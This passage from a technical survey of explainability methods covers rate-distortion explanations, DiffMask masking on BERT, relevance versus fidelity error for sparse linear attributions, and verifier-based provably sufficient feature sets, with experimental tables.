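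Macdonald and colleagues compared both versions with SHAP, LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs on altered inputs) and five methods based on gradients or backward passes. They started from a random image and restored the original pixels in order of relevance, measuring the distortion at each stage. They averaged over 50 images per dataset, with 512 random fillings per image for handwritten digits and 64 for colour photographs. They measured distortion using the original network, so errors in the Gaussian propagation could not make the new method look better than it was.

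Rate-distortion explanation reduced distortion fastest on the digits. On the photographs, it reduced distortion fastest while few pixels were in place, but other methods had lower distortion at some later points. The test favours a method that minimises distortion directly, so the result is not evidence that SHAP estimated Shapley values badly.

### Predicting the mask with DiffMask

Rate-distortion explanation solves a new optimisation problem for every input. DiffMask, which De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) introduced in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, trains small classifiers to predict which words or word pieces a language model can do without. Let *z_i* be 1 if token *i* stays and 0 if a baseline vector *b* replaces it. Training solves

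$$\min_{\phi,\,b} \sum_{x} \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[z_i \ne 0] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{div}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\bigr) \le m \ \text{ for every } x$$

where φ stands for the classifiers' weights, *x̂* is the masked input and div measures how far its output is from the original. The training also learns *b*, because a vector of zeros may carry meaning for a language model.

Two changes make this trainable. Training samples the masks from a distribution that allows exact zeros but still has useful gradients. A term λ(div − *m*), added to the objective, replaces the hard constraint, and training raises the multiplier λ when the divergence exceeds the margin. This pushes the model towards the constraint but doesn't guarantee that any particular input will satisfy it.

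De Cao and colleagues tested the relaxation against exact erasure on a small film-review classifier. They optimised a separate mask for each sentence and used only sentences of up to 25 words (54% of the data), because exact search took too long on longer ones. The relaxation found an optimal mask for 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, a standard method for training with random choices.

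They then trained the mask predictor for a 12-layer version of the language model BERT. On the validation reviews, BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 37.9% to 38.3% with 46.3% of the input tokens masked, and to 38.9% with 67.6% of the hidden states masked instead. These scores compare BERT's predictions with human labels, so they could stay level even if some individual predictions changed. In a more direct test, on question answering, a larger BERT model with over 95% of the tokens masked still gave its original answer more than 90% of the time in nearly all cases.

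### Features that a model used but did not need

De Cao and colleagues object that erasure suffers from hindsight bias. A feature may be unnecessary for the output even though the model had to process it to determine that.

A network trained to decide whether a sequence of digits contains more of one digit than another, for example more 8s than 1s, was right over 99% of the time, so it must have counted both. Erasure keeps a single 8 and discards everything else, because one 8 still outnumbers zero 1s. That 8 is enough to produce the same answer, but it poorly describes how the network reached that answer on the full sequence.

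Shapley values do better here. In a sequence with three 8s, two 1s and some other digits, if removed digits count as neither 8s nor 1s, each 8 has a Shapley value of 8/15, each 1 has −3/10 and each other digit has 0. The negative values show that the 1s count against the output, but the user cannot read a sufficient set of digits from the values.

The same problem appeared in question answering. BERT used a short passage to answer a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Erasure removed the question and all of the passage except the words of the answer, so the model had nothing else to choose.

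DiffMask limits hindsight by giving the mask predictor only the hidden states up to a given layer and by using the same predictor for every input. In the digit task, the embedding layer holds no information about which digits the question concerns, so the predictor keeps all of them. After the next layer, it keeps only the 8s and 1s. For the Broncos question, it keeps the words of the question, the word "practice" and the names that were possible answers.

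In the digit task, De Cao and colleagues could work out that the network needed all the hidden states for the two digits in question. They measured how far each method's attributions were from an equal split among these states, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Exact erasure and Integrated Gradients both scored 0.27, and DiffMask scored 0.00. When they optimised DiffMask's masks separately for each input, the results again resembled those of erasure. Since the objective is the same in both cases, the improvement comes from the shared predictor and its limited view.

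This remedy has limits. If a small classifier cannot tell from the hidden states that a token is unnecessary, the information may still be there in a form it cannot read. The objection also matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the output would stay the same if the other features were removed, because erasure tests that correctly.

### Relevance error and fidelity error

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) combine sufficient sets with linear attributions, since a set of features alone doesn't show how strongly each one affects the output or in which direction. Their explanation is a list of weights *w*, at most *k* of them nonzero, that must reproduce the model's output at the input *x*: *w* · *x* = *f*(*x*). The features are yes-or-no statements coded as 1 and −1. In their example of a loan with an 8% interest rate, a low debt ratio contributes −3 points and a short credit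 history contributes +11.

They measure two errors over random inputs *z* near *x*:

$$\text{relevance error} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(f(z)-f(x)\bigr)^2 \,\Big|\, w\cdot z = w\cdot x\Bigr]$$

$$\text{fidelity error} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(w\cdot z - f(z)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The relevance error measures how much the model's output varies among inputs that are indistinguishable from *x* under the explanation. The fidelity error measures how well the weighted sum predicts the output across all nearby inputs. The fidelity error resembles infidelity, but it randomly changes feature values instead of removing features.

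Relevance error and fidelity error can disagree even for a model that outputs 1 if any of three features is present and −1 otherwise. Assume that every combination of features is equally likely. An explanation that puts all the weight on the first feature has a relevance error of 0, because that feature guarantees the output. Its fidelity error is 3/8, because it wrongly predicts −1 whenever the first feature is absent and another is present. Shapley values, with a baseline of three absent features, give each feature a weight of 1/3. The relevance error is still 0 and the fidelity error falls to 5/24, but the explanation now uses all three features.

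Minimising the relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. The fidelity error is much easier to estimate from samples, and Koriche and colleagues prove that it limits the relevance error:

$$\text{relevance error} \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

σ controls how close the random inputs stay to *x*. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−σ), so all *k* features in the explanation keep theirs with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−σ)^*k*. When they all do, *w* · *z* equals *f*(*x*), and the two errors measure the same difference. The average error over these cases is at most 1/*p* times the average over all cases, which gives the bound. With *k* = 5, 1/*p* is 4.8 for σ = 1 and 1.3 for σ = 3. The converse fails, as the explanation with a single weight shows.

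They tested the approach on neural networks for 16 tabular datasets. To minimise the fidelity error, they used an exact solver with a two-minute time limit and an approximate algorithm that takes about a tenth of a second. The table compares the exact solver with LIME for *k* = 5 and σ = 1.

| Dataset | Fidelity error, solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, solver | Relevance error, LIME |
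|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME often had the lower fidelity error, but its relevance error was higher on 15 datasets and equal on one. It doesn't have to reproduce the output at *x*, so it can fit the surrounding inputs better at the expense of the prediction it is explaining. It failed to reproduce that output in all 160 cases. Each dataset had only ten inputs, with large differences between them, so the consistent direction across datasets is stronger evidence than the result for any one dataset.

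KernelSHAP was not part of the comparison. Shapley values usually give every feature some credit, and keeping only the five largest would break completeness.

One weakness is that the errors depend partly on random inputs that cannot exist. The method splits a numerical attribute such as income into as many as four ranges, with one feature for each, and then changes these features independently. At σ = 1, about 60% of the samples put a four-range attribute in no range or in several at once. Koriche and colleagues leave it to future work to sample from distributions that follow the data.

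Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, make the same complaint about methods that search for sufficient sets after training. They instead train a network to output a small sufficient set with each prediction. They report that this is faster than searching afterwards, with comparable accuracy, but it can't explain a network that is already in use.

### Sets with a proof of sufficiency

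Random filling can miss a rare filling that changes the prediction. A provably sufficient set has no such filling, because the prediction must stay the same for every allowed value of the other features. A program called a verifier checks a set by computing bounds on the network's output over all these values. Each check is NP-hard in general.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual procedure for neural networks, which starts with all the features and drops one whenever the verifier confirms that the rest are still sufficient. The problem that stopped this procedure on the neuron doesn't arise here, because adding features to a provably sufficient set keeps it sufficient. The resulting set is subset-minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency, so it is an abductive explanation in the sense of the previous section.

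Dropping features one at a time may not find the smallest set. Suppose a model outputs 1 if A is present or if B and C both are. Dropping A first means B and C must both be kept, while dropping B first allows C to be dropped too, leaving only A. Finding the smallest set for a general network is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so under standard assumptions it takes an exponential number of verifier checks in the worst case.

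*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) avoids this for networks that add up a separate function of each feature. If the features vary independently, each can lower the winning score by at most a fixed amount. A user can then free the features that can lower it least first. If the score is 5 above the threshold and four features could lower it by 1, 2, 3 and 4, freeing the first two lowers the score by at most 3, but also freeing the third could lower it by 6. The smallest sufficient set is therefore the last two features.

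Such networks leave out interactions between features. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) add them back in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* They prove that the search becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again even if no interaction involves more than a fixed number of features, and they offer two ways around this.

The first is a stricter definition of sufficiency, which lets the free features take different values in different parts of the network. In their example, one part outputs −2 or 3 depending on a shared feature, and the other outputs 3 or −2. The true total is always 1, but if the feature can take a different value in each part, the total can be −4. The stricter test may therefore reject a sufficient set but never accepts an insufficient one, so its errors are always conservative, unlike those from DASP's independence assumption.

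The second way is to train the network so that its features fall into small groups that don't interact with one another. The sets are then the smallest possible under the ordinary definition. The table gives their average size as a percentage of all features, next to the sizes from the usual procedure with two deletion orders.

| Dataset | Smallest set | Fixed order | Order by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
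| Adult | 19.5% | 25.7% | 23.7% |
| California Housing | 15.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| COMPAS | 19.7% | 31.5% | 23.7% |
| German Credit | 31.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% |
| HELOC | 21.1% | 55.2% | 62.3% |

On HELOC, a credit dataset, the new algorithm averaged 12 minutes per explanation, while the usual procedure took at least 50. On California Housing, it took 50 seconds instead of 10. Restricting the interactions to small groups changed the networks' test scores by less than 0.02 compared with allowing all pairs.

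The proofs in these experiments cover changes of at most 0.1 to each free feature. Occlusion and baseline Shapley values measure the effect of replacing features with baseline values. A set that is sufficient against the small changes may not preserve the prediction when baseline values replace the other features. Refaeli and colleagues also ran tests over the full range of inputs, where the same definition gives a stronger guarantee.
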